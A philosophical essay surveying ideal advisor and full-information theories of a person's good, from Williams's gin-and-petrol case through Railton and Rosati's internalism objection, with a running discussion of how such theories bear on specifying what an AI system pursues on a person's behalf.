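# Ideal Advisor Theories and the Design of Idealized Deliberation

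## Asking a better-informed version of a person

Ideal advisor theories are a family of views in moral philosophy about what makes something good for a person, in the sense of making that person's own life go better. They begin with what the person wants and then correct it. A thing is good for someone, on these views, if a version of that person who knew all the relevant facts, and reasoned about them without mistakes, would want them to have it or pursue it. Henry Sidgwick considered an early form of the idea in 1874, and John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton worked out modern ones a century later. The name comes from a critic, Connie Rosati (1995). (It is easy to confuse these theories with Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory of 1952, which concerns what an impartial onlooker would approve of morally, and has no particular person's good in view.)

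Since 2004, a few writers on artificial intelligence have proposed a similar idea. They would have a very capable AI system work out what some person, or everyone, would want after learning more and thinking longer, and pursue that instead of a written list of goals. Philosophers have long argued about whether a better-informed advisor still speaks for the person who gets the advice, and the same argument applies to the AI proposals.

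### Gin and petrol

The standard illustration of why wants need correcting comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1981), he describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in front of him is gin, when it is petrol. Williams asks whether the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it.

Williams is drawn both ways. If the man drinks the petrol, his desire for gin explains why, and he acts rationally given what he believes. But it would be very odd to say that he has a reason to drink petrol, and more natural to say that he thinks he has one. Williams accepts the more natural description. He concludes that a desire gives a person no reason to act if the desire depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong that the act would help to satisfy it. The man's mistake fits the first condition if we describe him as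 wanting to drink what is in the bottle, since he wants that only because of his error. It fits the second if we describe him as wanting gin, since he is wrong only about how to satisfy that desire.

Williams was writing about reasons for action, but his case also applies to a person's good, because the man wants the drink and it would be bad for him. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, thinks the two topics run parallel here and adds cases that don't involve a misleading bottle. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would be doomed. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it but would love it. If a person's good were simply whatever they now want, marrying him would be good for the woman, and eating pineapple would not be good for the person who has never tried it.

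Loeb (1995) describes two intuitions that keep many philosophers from defining a person's good independently of what she wants. It is hard to see how something could be good for her if it has no link to anything that does or could move her. It is also hard to believe that any motive is enough, including those she has only because she is misinformed. Full-information accounts try to respect both intuitions. They distinguish the actual self, the person with her present knowledge, desires and values, from an idealized self, a counterfactual version of her with better information, better reasoning or some other improvement. The set of improvements is called the idealization. On these accounts, what the idealized self would want if she knew everything relevant determines what is good for the actual self.

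Ideal advisor theories, as formulated by Railton among others, ask what a person's fully informed self would want her uninformed self to do. The informed self is called an "advisor" because her desires for her own situation may not suit the uninformed self. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in an essay comparing these theories with a proposal for AI, give the example of someone who wants to go to a film. It would be good for her to look up the session times, but her fully informed counterpart has no desire to do so because she already knows them. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, puts the theory as a question anyone might ask: what would my fully informed self have me pursue?

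### Stipulating a better self, or growing one

A theorist can stipulate an idealized self, such as a counterpart of the man with the bottle who thinks infinitely fast and sees every logical consequence of what he knows. Muehlhauser and Williamson contrast this with extrapolation, which describes what the person would be like after certain changes or experiences. An extrapolated self need not be ideal in any respect, but it must come from the actual person by some process. A theorist can list the traits of a stipulated self without saying how anyone would acquire them.

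It makes no difference to the drinker whether we posit a counterpart who knows that the bottle holds petrol or let the man himself sniff it, because either way he puts it down. The choice matters when the improvements are large. Rosati describes full-information accounts as trying to lift people out of their limited perspectives into "the unlimited bird's-eye perspective", from which a person would know what each of her possible lives would be like to live. Nobody has had that perspective, and nobody knows how a human being would reach it. A theorist can stipulate a fully informed counterpart without explaining how the person would become one, but then has to say what makes that counterpart a version of her and not of someone else.

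Extrapolation connects the advisor to the person, since the advisor develops from her. But people also change through things like concussions and years in a cult, so a later self doesn't necessarily see more clearly than the earlier self it developed from. Whoever extrapolates still has to identify which changes count as improvements.

### Definition or evidence

Suppose the better-informed woman says: don't marry him. What does her saying so do?

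On the constitutive use of an idealized self, the informed woman's verdict (or the preference behind it) makes the marriage bad for the actual woman. Sobel puts this in terms of grounding, saying that desires of the right sort ground the truth about a person's good and do not merely track it. On the epistemic use, the verdict is testimony, like a doctor's or a good friend's. The marriage is bad for the actual woman because of whatever makes a marriage bad, and the informed woman is well placed to notice.

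To illustrate the difference, Sobel reports an analogy from David Enoch, a critic of the constitutive use. We use a watch to find out the time, which doesn't depend on what the watch shows. The watch can therefore be ten minutes slow, and its owner has good reason to charge the battery and clean the mechanism. If the time were simply whatever this watch displayed, the watch could not be slow, and a flat battery would not be a defect.

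So a procedure that someone offers as evidence may err, and the sensible things to ask about it are how often and how badly. A definition has no such latitude. If being good for a person just is being what her idealized self would want for her, the verdict cannot miss, and when it strikes everyone as absurd there is nothing left to blame but the definition. One absurd case can sink it, even a far-fetched one. Muehlhauser and Williamson apply this to AI: a theory of what value is owes a plausible answer in all cases, while a technique that helps an AI learn what someone values owes only reasonable accuracy. One of their worries concerns an idealized self who has not lived all the lives she is comparing, and who therefore gives some feature of her own life too much weight or too little. For a definition that might be fatal. For a technique it depends on whether the error is small enough to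 live with. (They also ask that a definition answer unambiguously, which seems too much. A good account of what a heap of sand is will leave some piles undecided, and "what is best for her" may well be vague in the same way.)

Anyone who treats an informed self's verdicts as evidence should also be able to say what they are evidence of. James Griffin's view suggests one answer. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) reports that Griffin holds desires to be subordinate to the good, so that it is reasonable to desire only what is already desirable or valuable. Informed people's verdicts would then be good evidence because informed people see more of what is worth wanting. Someone who doubts that there are any such prior facts about value can't give this answer, and needs some other account of what a mistaken verdict would be mistaken about.

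AI also raises a practical problem. A friend's advice can be wrong, but one can ignore it. If a machine carries out the idealized self's verdict and nobody can overrule it, calling the verdict "evidence" changes little for the person affected, because any errors still take effect.

### Filling in the conditions

This kind of instruction to an AI has roughly the form "do what this person would conclude under conditions S". S is the deliberation setting, which specifies what information the counterfactual person gets, how long she has to think, which abilities she has and what tools she may use. The instruction is incomplete until someone specifies S. A comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's essay makes a similar point about chess. A programmer who is told only that the machine should make good moves, and that a good move is a wise and well-informed one, has nothing he can program. If he is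 told which board positions count as winning, he can at least begin to search. "What a fully informed and rational person would want" is much closer to the first instruction.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster". Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to specify such a goal precisely. Among other things, both were proposing values for S.

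For the man with the bottle, S can be tiny. He only needs to learn what is in the bottle, which could take ten seconds, and nothing else about him changes. In harder cases, the actual self, a programmer, or whoever else writes the specification must decide how much more to include, without knowing what conclusion the deliberation will reach. The person inside the setting cannot decide this, because she does not exist until someone has fixed the setting.

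Suppose a devout woman called Mara prays every morning, keeps the fasts, gives a tenth of her income to her congregation and hopes that her children will hold to the faith after her. An AI system is going to manage her savings and answer her letters, often when she can't review what it does. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) discusses the theoretical and practical challenges for similar systems, personalized AI advisors. Mara has to write the system's instructions. She distrusts her snap judgments and can't foresee enough to write a list of rules, so she writes, "Do what I would conclude under conditions S."

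The first entries are easy. If the treasurer of Mara's congregation is stealing the donations, she would want to know, and would want the money to reach the congregation some other way. As in the petrol case, her idealized self knows one fact that she doesn't, and correcting her serves a wish she already had.

Mara then considers giving her idealized self more to go on. This self would have a quicker mind and twenty years to read history, philosophy and the scholarship on her scriptures. She would talk at length with people who have left the faith and people who have joined it, and she would know the life Mara would have had without it as vividly as if she remembered it. The example doesn't assume that the faith is false, so the idealized Mara might still believe as firmly as ever, and on better grounds. But she might also lose her faith, in which case the AI, following its instructions,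 would stop the donations and draft a kind letter to the congregation. Would it have saved Mara from a lifelong mistake, or let a stranger with her memories decide what happens to her savings?

Williams's two descriptions of the drinker help locate the problem. Mara's wish to give may be like the wish to drink what is in this bottle. It depends on a belief, and if the belief is false, the wish goes and she has lost nothing she should want back. Or it may be closer to the wish for gin. She may want to stand by the people who buried her parents, or to live in gratitude, and losing her belief would change only how she can satisfy those wants. Mara would probably say that it is some of each and that she can't separate the two. Her beliefs and cares developed together, whereas the man's belief about the bottle has nothing to do with his taste for gin.

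Williams thinks a person's motives include ways of evaluating, patterns of emotional reaction, personal loyalties and commitments as well as desires, and that deliberation can remove some motives and create others. For example, someone who imagines an outcome concretely for the first time may stop wanting it. So the fact that the idealized Mara cares about different things does not prove that anyone has tampered with her.

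Williams does set a limit. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. On Williams's argument, the family are right only if Owen could come to want to join by deliberating from motives he already has. Mara could apply the same test and ask whether she could reach unbelief by deliberating from something she cares about now. She might, since many believers care about the truth, and one who does may accept in advance that she would give up the faith if it proved false. But twenty years of clever company might instead simply wear her faith away. The test is loose, because Williams lets imagination and other people's persuasion play a part in deliberation, and much of what happens to a person over twenty years could count as one or the other.

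Mara still has to write her specification. For each thing she might put into S, she needs to know whether it would correct her or replace her with someone else.

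## The case for full information

Philosophers who hold full-information accounts would tell Mara to put a great deal into S. They added conditions over more than a century, usually to address a particular way a person can get her own good wrong, such as never having tried something or choosing in a panic. The formulas below run from the simplest conditions to the most elaborate, which is only roughly their order of publication. In them, A is the actual self and X is anything A might have or do.

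### From Mill to Lewis

In 1861 John Stuart Mill proposed settling which of two pleasures is better by asking people who have had both. Sobel takes the root idea of this "competent judges" test to concern one person's preferences, and options of any kind:

X is better for A than Y if and only if A, fully acquainted with both, would prefer X to Y, moral considerations aside.

The last clause allows for self-sacrifice. A woman who knows everything about kidney donation may still choose to give a kidney to a stranger, but it would be odd to conclude that the operation is good for her. Every later version needs a similar clause, and Sobel admits that philosophers have found it hard to say which informed desires to exclude.

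Mill's judges must have tried both options, which is fine for wine and poetry. But the woman who wants to marry her high school sweetheart can't live through the marriage and then through the life without it before she decides. Henry Sidgwick put foresight in the place of experience:

Something is good for a person, on the whole, if and only if they would now want it if they accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every course of action open to them.

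(Sidgwick himself held back from adopting this. He thought that common sense takes a person's good to carry a demand of reason, which a forecast of desires leaves out.)

Foresight doesn't help much when two futures both appeal. A student may see with perfect clarity what it would be like to be a surgeon and what it would be like to sail for a living, and want both. John Rawls, in 1971, had the person choose among whole plans of life:

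X is good for A if and only if X belongs to the plan of life that A would choose after deliberating carefully with full knowledge of the relevant facts.

Rawls accepted that his account of a person's good applies even to people with strange desires. He imagined a man clever enough to live by solving hard mathematical problems for a fee, whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls concluded that, although we might first suspect a neurosis, counting grass is good for the man if his nature really is like that.

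People can also have the facts and a plan and still choose badly because they are furious or frightened, or careless with the logic. The economist John Harsanyi, whom Sobel lists among the theory's supporters, distinguished the "manifest" preferences that show in a person's behaviour from the person's "true" preferences:

X is good for A if and only if A would prefer X if A knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the utmost care, and were in a state of mind that favours rational choice.

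Harsanyi granted that people want things that are bad for them, but he thought this makes sense only if those wants conflict with their deeper preferences. His condition that the person be in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice gives little guidance, however, because we can't identify that state of mind without already knowing which choices are rational.

Richard Brandt described a procedure instead, in 1979. In what he called cognitive psychotherapy, a person brings the relevant facts to mind again and again, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. Brandt took from the psychology of learning the idea that many desires begin as associations, and that an association weakens when experience keeps failing to bear it out. Someone who grew up poor may crave money far beyond any use she has for it, and dwelling often enough on what the money actually does for her may wear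 the craving down. A desire that lasts through the treatment counts as rational, and so does one that the treatment produces:

X is good for A if and only if A would want X after cognitive psychotherapy.

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor who has an offer from Los Angeles. The professor would prefer the new post if the thought of leaving Harvard did not appal him. Velleman says this aversion may well be the sort that cognitive psychotherapy would extinguish. If it is, then by Brandt's test the professor would be better off moving.

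Sidgwick required a perfect forecast, but Brandt, as Murphy (1999) points out, included only "established facts", so a person could actually go through some of the treatment. Brandt also excluded other people's prestige, their praise and blame, and any rewards they might offer, so that only the facts would have an influence. Mara could follow the same rule by considering the scholarship on her scriptures and setting aside the charm of the people who bring it to her.

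An addict may know everything about his drug, in the most vivid detail, and still want it. He may also hate himself for wanting it. David Lewis used this kind of case in 1989 to separate desiring a thing from valuing it, which he took to be desiring to desire it. He also dropped the treatment, and required only that the person imagine the thing as fully as anyone could:

X is good for A if and only if A, with the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with X, would want to want X.

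(Lewis was writing about value in general, and the formula adapts his view to one person's good.) He thought we already do something like this. As Sobel reports the argument, a person who is unsure whether something would be good for her tries to imagine it more fully, and assumes that doing so improves her beliefs about it.

### Lonnie's glass of milk

All of these theorists ask what the improved person would want, or want to want, for herself. But she may not need the same things she needed before she was improved. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, instead asks what she would want for her former self.

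Railton starts with subjective interests, meaning a person's wants, conscious or not, and compares them to tastes. To call sugar sweet is to say that it ordinarily produces a certain sensation in us. Similarly, to take an interest in something is to be made in such a way that it ordinarily attracts us. Such wants reflect ignorance and confusion too often to settle what is good for anyone. So Railton imagines giving a person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with complete knowledge of his body, his psychology, his history and circumstances, and the laws that govern them. He calls the resulting person A+. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want, or to pursue, if A+ found himself in A's actual condition.

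Railton's example is Lonnie, who is travelling abroad and feels wretched. His stomach is upset, he misses home, and he craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus can see that Lonnie is dehydrated, which travellers often fail to notice in themselves. He can see that milk is hard to digest and would make both the stomach and the dehydration worse, while plenty of clear fluids would soon put Lonnie right and ease the homesickness too. He also knows just how little Lonnie would enjoy them. With all this in mind, Lonnie-Plus would want to want clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place. So, for Railton:

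X is good for A if and only if A+, were he in A's actual condition and circumstances, would want A to want or pursue X.

(He means good in the non-moral sense. Like Rawls with the grass-counter, he allows that a person's good may include things the rest of us find repulsive. He would rather criticise those things as cruel or philistine than insist that they could never be part of anyone's good.)

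Railton argues that the fluids are good for Lonnie because of the facts that Lonnie-Plus relies on, not because Lonnie-Plus wants him to have them. These facts include Lonnie's dehydration, his present tastes, his ability to acquire new ones, and the drinks he can get. Railton compares Lonnie-Plus to a perfectly informed physicist who puts the chance of a certain rate of decay in a piece of uranium at one in five. The laws of physics, not her estimate, make the chance one in five, and she gives that figure because of them.

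This places Railton's advisor somewhere between the constitutive and the epistemic use. Lonnie-Plus responds to facts that don't depend on him, as a doctor would. But those facts amount to an interest of Lonnie's only because they would lead a fully informed Lonnie to want something. Railton hopes eventually to do without A+. He suggests that if we had a general theory of how desires change with beliefs, we could work out A's interests from the facts about A. In the meantime, he proposes that we might reach A+ by a long series of small changes in belief, each of which we understand, provided that the order of the changes makes no difference, which he calls "a big 'if'".

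Lonnie's case looks easy for the theory because he already wants to feel better and is wrong only about how. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, gives a harder case. David is also miserable in a foreign country. He wants to turn on the radio, which has only dull news, and he doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang supposes that music is good for David for its own sake, so no further aim of David's explains why he should go. The theory therefore needs another way to explain what David-Plus would want for him.

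Zhuang thinks every answer fails. Suppose nobody but David-Plus could know. Zhuang says David's good would then rest on what David thinks is good for him, which makes the account circular. This seems wrong. Lonnie was dehydrated before anyone noticed, and there may likewise be a fact about what David-Plus would want that nobody can discover. Suppose instead that David-Plus goes by David's present love of music. Zhuang objects that David's good would then depend on his state of mind, whereas Railton wanted values to be objective. But Railton only claimed that a person's interests don't depend on what anyone believes about them, and David's love of music is as much a fact about him as his weight. Zhuang also makes a better point here, which is that some people have never heard music and would love it. Finally, suppose David would come to love music only with full information. Then the actual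 David, who may have no feeling for music, can fairly ask what that has to do with him. Railton has no quick reply, and the problem gets harder the more David-Plus differs from David.

### Following an example or taking advice

Michael Smith, who defends a similar view of reasons for action, distinguishes an example model from an advice model. On the example model, a person should do what her idealized self would want to do in her place. On the advice model, she should do what her idealized self would want her to do. The filmgoer who needs the session times may well miss her film if she follows the example of a counterpart who doesn't want to look them up. Railton makes the general point in a footnote. A+ wants no more information for himself, because there is none left to get, but he might still want to want it if he were in A's place.

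Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, recounts Smith's example, adapted from Gary Watson, of a squash player who loses so humiliatingly that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would go up to the opponent and shake hands, but if the actual player did so, she would be unable to resist hitting her opponent. An advisor who knew this would want the player to walk off the court and calm down. Sušnik (2017), in *Ideal Self In Non-Ideal Circumstances*, discusses a man who keeps making logical mistakes and has the chance to take a logic course. His ideal self never makes logical mistakes and so has no motive to enrol, but the man himself surely has a reason to.

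Philosophers call the error in such cases the conditional fallacy. It is the mistake of explaining a fact in terms of what would happen under a certain condition, without noticing that the condition would remove the fact. If a man needs the course because he is bad at logic, we can't detect that need by asking what he would want if he were good at logic. Robert Johnson (1999) used the fallacy against the view that a person's reasons depend on what would motivate an ideal version of her. Some of her reasons exist only because she falls short of the ideal, so her ideal self cannot share them.

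The advice model avoids this, but it must explain what the advisor bases the advice on. Shemmer compares the advisor to John, who wants his neighbour to clean their common path more often, a desire that serves John. We could stipulate that the advisor is benevolent, but benevolence means promoting someone's good, which is the notion the theorist set out to define.

Railton's wording meets part of this difficulty. His A+ considers what he would want if he himself had to live in A's condition, so ordinary concern for himself takes the place of kindness towards another person. But Railton concedes that A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside the desires he has now, including any that concern A. He compares this to a problem of measurement. Asking people about their preferences tends to change what they report, and idealizing a person to discover his interests may likewise disturb what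 we wanted to observe. Railton doesn't think this justifies scepticism about interests, but he thinks we need a theory of the disturbance and should be cautious until we have one.

### Advice that moves nobody

Johnson also attacked the advice model directly. Sušnik recounts his example of a man who wakes up believing he is James Bond. The man's ideal self would advise him to see a doctor because he is deluded. But the man can't act for that reason, because he doesn't believe he is deluded, and his ideal self can't either, because he has no delusion to treat. Bernard Williams held that a reason must be something that could explain what a person does. Johnson concluded that the advice model connects reasons to advice but not to motivation.

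In 2001 David Sobel raised much the same doubt, which Tubert quotes at length: a consideration may ground the idealized self's advice without being able to explain anything either self does. Sobel also argued that idealization turns us into "such different creatures" that it would be surprising if the same things were good for the ideal self and the ordinary one. Sušnik then asks why an advisor who only has to know the facts and reason well must be an ideal version of me, when a wise stranger would do.

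Tubert's defence of the advice model starts by distinguishing the desires an advisor has to take as given from those the advisor can correct. A craving for pickles is part of a person's circumstances and gives her a reason to eat some, but the wish to drink from the glass of petrol is not part of them. The difference is whether a desire depends on other desires through reasoning. Suppose a woman wants to take the number 5 bus because she wants to spend the day at the beach and believes that the bus goes there. Tubert calls her wish to take the bus a motivated desire, and an advisor can correct it if the bus goes somewhere else. Her wish for a day at the beach may simply have been there when she woke up. It is unmotivated because no reasoning produced it, so the advisor has to leave it alone. On Tubert's model, then, a person has a reason to do something if and only if a version of her who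 deliberates soundly would advise it, given her unmotivated desires and what she is capable of doing.

Tubert answers Johnson by having every piece of advice begin from something that already moves the actual person. She replies to Sobel that a reason need not explain what the person actually does, as long as there is a possible world in which she is in the same circumstances and acts because of that reason. Her model also suggests an answer to Sušnik, though admirers of the ideal self may not welcome it. If the advisor works from the woman's own basic desires and corrects only her facts and reasoning, then a well-informed stranger who did the same would give the same advice. The advice is hers because it starts from her desires, and it hardly matters who gives it.

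Mara could use Tubert's distinction. Her wish to send money through the treasurer is motivated, and an advisor who knew about the theft would correct it. Her wish to stand by the people who buried her parents looks unmotivated, so the advisor would have to work around it. This gives her a far smaller S than twenty years of reading and argument would, because nobody would expect all her basic loyalties to stay the same over that time.

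The man who thinks he is Bond remains a problem for Tubert. Sušnik, who prefers Williams's own view to the advice model, accepts that the man has no reason to see a psychiatrist if he cannot discover his mistake, though he may have one if his other memories could lead him to doubt that he is Bond. Tubert seems to have to agree, because her advisor never recommends anything on grounds that the person cannot recognise. This may be acceptable as a claim about the man's reasons, but it is much harder to accept as a claim about his good, because treatment would be good for him whether or not he could see why.

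Railton's formula gives the right answer here, since the man's A+ would certainly want him to get treatment. Someone who wants only an account of a person's good can therefore adopt the advice model and leave Johnson's difficulty to theorists of reasons. But doing so loosens the link between what is good for a person and what can actually move him, and that link was one of the theory's main attractions.

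### Being wrong about one's own good

Each formula above combines the two intuitions that Loeb describes, one motivational and the other epistemological. The phrase "A would want" ties the formula to A's motivation, and the knowledge condition makes those wants reflect how things are. Without the knowledge condition, we are back with the man who drinks petrol. An expert who knows everything about A may still prescribe a life that does not appeal to A, so the formula also needs the reference to what A would want.

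Railton offers a reason to think that the two parts belong together. He observes that when people wonder whether something they want is good for them, they usually suspect that they know too little about it or that one or two striking features have captivated them. Learning that they would still want it with full information would ease the doubt, and learning that they would not would increase it. The desire might persist, but most people would count the discovery against acting on it. Railton concedes that reason and logic may not require this response, which may be "merely psychological", so someone who learned that her informed self opposed her plan and was unmoved would not necessarily be making an error he could identify.

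Loeb thinks these intuitions partly explain the resilience of full-information theories, though he discusses them in order to argue that we should ultimately reject the theories. The view still has supporters, including Fumagalli, whose *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* defends it mainly as an account of individual welfare, because judgments about whole societies raise further complications.

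The best argument for the theory is that it explains how people can be wrong about their own good without assuming that values exist independently of them. People are plainly sometimes wrong about what is good for them, and not only about how to get what they want. If a person's good were whatever she wants most, she could never want the wrong thing. If goodness were a property independent of what anyone cares about, error would be easy to explain, but we would have to say what this property is, how people detect it, and why it should matter to someone whom it could never move.

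On Railton's account, a person is wrong about his good when what he wants differs from what A+ would want for him, and the only facts involved are facts about him and his surroundings. Railton says that value of this kind exists only because humans do. Still, whether clear fluids are good for Lonnie no more depends on Lonnie's opinion than his weight does. (David Enoch asks why a theorist who bases value on desire is entitled to improve the desires at all. That challenge is separate, and a defender has to meet it.)

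Railton also uses the difference between wants and interests to explain what happens to people. Tad, a traveller in the same state as Lonnie, wants clear fluids, drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. Tad does better because his wants are closer to his interests. Doing what he wanted can't explain the difference, since Lonnie did what he wanted too. Nor can Tad's belief that his wants were good for him, since a man who felt just as sure about milk would still feel ill.

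People can close the gap between their wants and their interests without being told anything. Lonnie gives in and drinks the milk, and soon feels much worse. Passing a small shop, he sees a 7-Up sign, goes in because the name is familiar, and drinks two bottles. His mood improves within a few hours, and after buying more and sleeping, he feels much better. After several trips like this, he wants clear drinks rather than milk when he is ill abroad, though he may never have worked out why. Railton calls this kind of learning the wants/interests mechanism.

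If the mechanism is widespread, he expects people generally to be better judges of their own interests than outsiders are, and to improve with experience. He also expects people who are most alike to agree most about what is desirable. He does not claim to have established any of this, only that it fits what many people already believe. He also does not think the mechanism is reliable. In his view, people can live a normal life without ever recognising some of their most fundamental interests, because they never have the experience that would have changed what they want.

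## The objection that the idealized self no longer speaks for the person

After a few bad nights abroad, Lonnie comes to want clear drinks without any help from Lonnie-Plus, so he has little reason to object that the advice was foreign to him. Full-information accounts don't guarantee such agreement. A person's idealized self may want something for her that she rejects now and would still reject however patiently anyone explained it. Rosati (1995) argues in *Full Information Accounts of the Good* that the wishes of such a self need not have any authority for her.

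### The blunt friend

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Something can be good for a person only if it connects with what she cares about or could care about.
2. To grasp what each of her possible lives would be like, her idealized self needs emotional capacities that she may lack.
3. Someone with those capacities may care about different things.
4. So she may not care about what her idealized self cares about, and may not care what that self wants for her.
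5. So her idealized self's wishes need not have authority for her, and they can't be what makes things good for her.

Only the first three are premises, and the rest is supposed to follow. Norlin (1995) illustrates the argument with a person who freely tells friends about their faults. The person's advisor has to know what this is like for the friends, and can't fully know it without feeling for them. So the advisor is more sympathetic than the person, and probably wants the person to keep quiet. But the person may have little sympathy, and may not care what a sympathetic version of themselves would want. Norlin compares this person to a chocolate-hater, who needn't order black bottom pie just because an imaginary self obsessed with chocolate wants her to.

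A defender might resist premise 2 by saying that the advisor could know that the friends are hurt, the way one knows the boiling point of water, and feel nothing. But full-information theorists have mostly asked for more than that. Sidgwick wanted the consequences fully imagined, and Lewis wanted the fullest imaginative acquaintance. They had good reason, since a list of pineapple's properties won't tell someone who has never tasted it whether she would like it. If the advisor has to know what pineapple tastes like, it presumably has to know what it is like to be a hurt friend.

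Premise 3 only has to hold for some people. New capacities need not make someone care about new things, and a skilled con man may feel exactly what his victims feel and go on robbing them. But a full-information account defines a person's good, so it faces a problem if even one person's advisor cares about things that mean nothing to that person.

The pie comparison is weaker than it looks. An advisor of Railton's sort asks what she would want if she were about to live with the actual woman's tastes, and she would leave the pie alone. The blunt man's case is harder to answer. His advisor might want him to become kinder even if kindness would get him nothing he now wants. Norlin leaves open whether ordinary people are like the chocolate-hater, which he regards as an empirical question.

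Murphy notes a similar debate in political philosophy. Rawls tried to justify principles of justice by asking what people would agree to in an imagined choice situation, and critics such as Ronald Dworkin questioned whether an imaginary agreement binds actual people. Someone who would have agreed to a contract hasn't agreed to it, and similarly, a man who would want to be kind if he were very different doesn't yet want to be kind.

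(Rosati also argues that no single self could grasp all of a person's possible lives at once. That is a separate objection, and the argument about authority would survive even if such a self were possible.)

### Accepting the conditions

Premise 1 is a form of internalism about a person's good, and many philosophers on both sides accept some version of it. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* presents it as the intuition that the goals by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her own. Railton, whom Rosati is criticising, accepts it too. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, quotes him as rejecting any "intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" on which that good might fail to engage him.

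But Railton requires only a connection with what a person would find attractive "at least if he were rational or aware", and an idealized self is rational and aware by design. If premise 1 requires only that the person would care about the thing once idealized, every full-information account satisfies it and Rosati's conclusions don't follow. If it requires that she care about the thing as she is now, the conclusions do follow, but the premise is too strong, since pineapple can be good for someone who has never wanted any. The argument needs a requirement stronger than the first and weaker than the second.

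Rosati proposed one in 1996 and called it two-tier internalism. As Hawkins explains it, the view uses two sets of conditions. Ideally authoritative conditions improve a person's judgment until it can't go wrong. Ordinary optimal conditions are just those of someone awake, sober, calm and in her right mind. Then:

Something is good for a person only if it meets two conditions. First, under ideally authoritative conditions, and thinking of herself as about to take her actual self's place, she would want it for her actual self. Second, under ordinary optimal conditions, she cares what she would want under those ideal conditions.

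The formula states only a necessary condition, which any account of a person's good has to meet.

The most important requirement is that A care what she would want under the ideal conditions. Without it, a theorist could connect almost anything to a person by choosing suitable conditions. Some brain operation might make anyone love collecting bricks, so everyone would care about bricks under certain conditions. But people who hear about the operation don't care what they would want after it. The requirement also isn't too demanding. The man with the petrol meets it as long as he cares what he would want if he knew what was in the bottle, and surely he does. He doesn't have to know that it holds petrol, or want to put it down.

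Mara could go through her specification in the same way. She cares what she would want if she knew that the treasurer was stealing. But suppose she had spent twenty years among people who have left the faith, and had vivid knowledge of a life she never led. She may well say that the opinions of a woman with those memories have no authority over her. In that case, under two-tier internalism, that woman's wishes do not settle what is good for Mara.

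Full-information accounts therefore pass the test only if people care what their fully informed selves would want for them. Railton thinks most people would care, but concedes that this may be only a fact about their psychology. That isn't enough, because the connection has to hold for everyone the definition covers, including the blunt man.

### Good now, or good later

Hawkins agrees with Rosati that a person's good must connect with her psychology, but thinks this connection is necessary only for the good a person has now, not for good that she could have.

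Her example is Samia, a newspaper writer. Several people insist that writing is good for Samia in itself. But she takes no pleasure in it, it leaves her drained and depressed, and she doesn't think it important. She does it to pay the bills. At this point, Hawkins says, it becomes very hard to believe that writing is intrinsically good for Samia now. So she proposes a constraint, slightly simplified here:

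If a person is aware of something, it is intrinsically good for her at a given time only if she responds positively to it then or has a lasting positive engagement with it. If she is unaware of it, it is intrinsically good for her at that time only if she would respond positively to it if she were aware of it.

The mention of lasting engagement covers friendships, which remain good for us even when we are thinking about something else. The clause about being unaware covers good things that happen without a person's knowledge. Hawkins keeps the imagined change as small as she can. A stays as she really is, except that she now knows about X, so we don't have to speculate about what a far more sensitive or intelligent Samia would feel.

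A natural objection is that a beginner may hate the first years of learning to write and still do well to continue. Hawkins replies that continuing is a good choice because it leads to things the beginner will value, but the misery isn't good in itself. She extends this to someone too depressed to respond to anything. Treatment is a good choice for him, and his family have every reason to go on supporting him, but their love isn't benefiting him yet. Many people will find that hard to accept, but Hawkins thinks this view helps to explain why depression is so bad.

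Hawkins requires no link at all between a person's motivation and the good she could have. One example is Maud, a religious ascetic who believes that pleasure comes from the devil. Suppose that pleasure is the only thing good for anyone. Then Maud's best choice may be to change her religious beliefs, though she needn't give up religion, and knowing exactly how much pleasure she would gain doesn't tempt her at all. To show that the problem isn't peculiar to hedonism, Hawkins adds Martha, an artist whose depressions feed her work. A drug would end them, but it would also alter her personality and make her art much worse. Hawkins stipulates that the life with the drug is better overall, with healthy relationships and other achievements that Martha would come to value. Martha may understand all this and still not want that life, particularly if she can't identify with the woman she would become.

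On this view, the blunt man's indifference to his advisor proves nothing, because he might come to value his kinder life once he was living it. Hawkins still distrusts the advisor, because she thinks a person might get what her informed self wants for her and find no value in it. A defender could answer that a good advisor would foresee the disappointment and recommend something else. But Hawkins doubts that any ideal conditions a human could be in would reliably show that person all the truths about her good.

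Hawkins makes the same point against two-tier internalism, and adds another that doesn't depend on it. Rosati's ideal conditions must reliably reveal what is good for a person, and the person must also accept their authority. But people accept the authority of very different conditions. The conditions Maud would trust are probably not the ones Martha would trust, and there is no reason to expect either set to be reliable. Many calm and sober people trust judgments made without full information, and arguing with them doesn't always change their minds. So the link between a person's cares and her good will hold for some people and fail for others, and Hawkins concludes that we shouldn't require it.

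Alexander Sarch rejects internalism. In *Internalism about a person's good* (Sarch 2010), he argues that none of Rosati's five arguments for it succeeds. He agrees that two-tier internalism is the best formulation of the idea, but claims that no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with it. Hawkins's cases suggest how that could happen. A theory on which something such as pleasure or achievement is good for people is consistent with two-tier internalism only if every one of them accepts the authority of conditions under which they would want it, so a single sober and stubborn person who doesn't is enough to make the two inconsistent.

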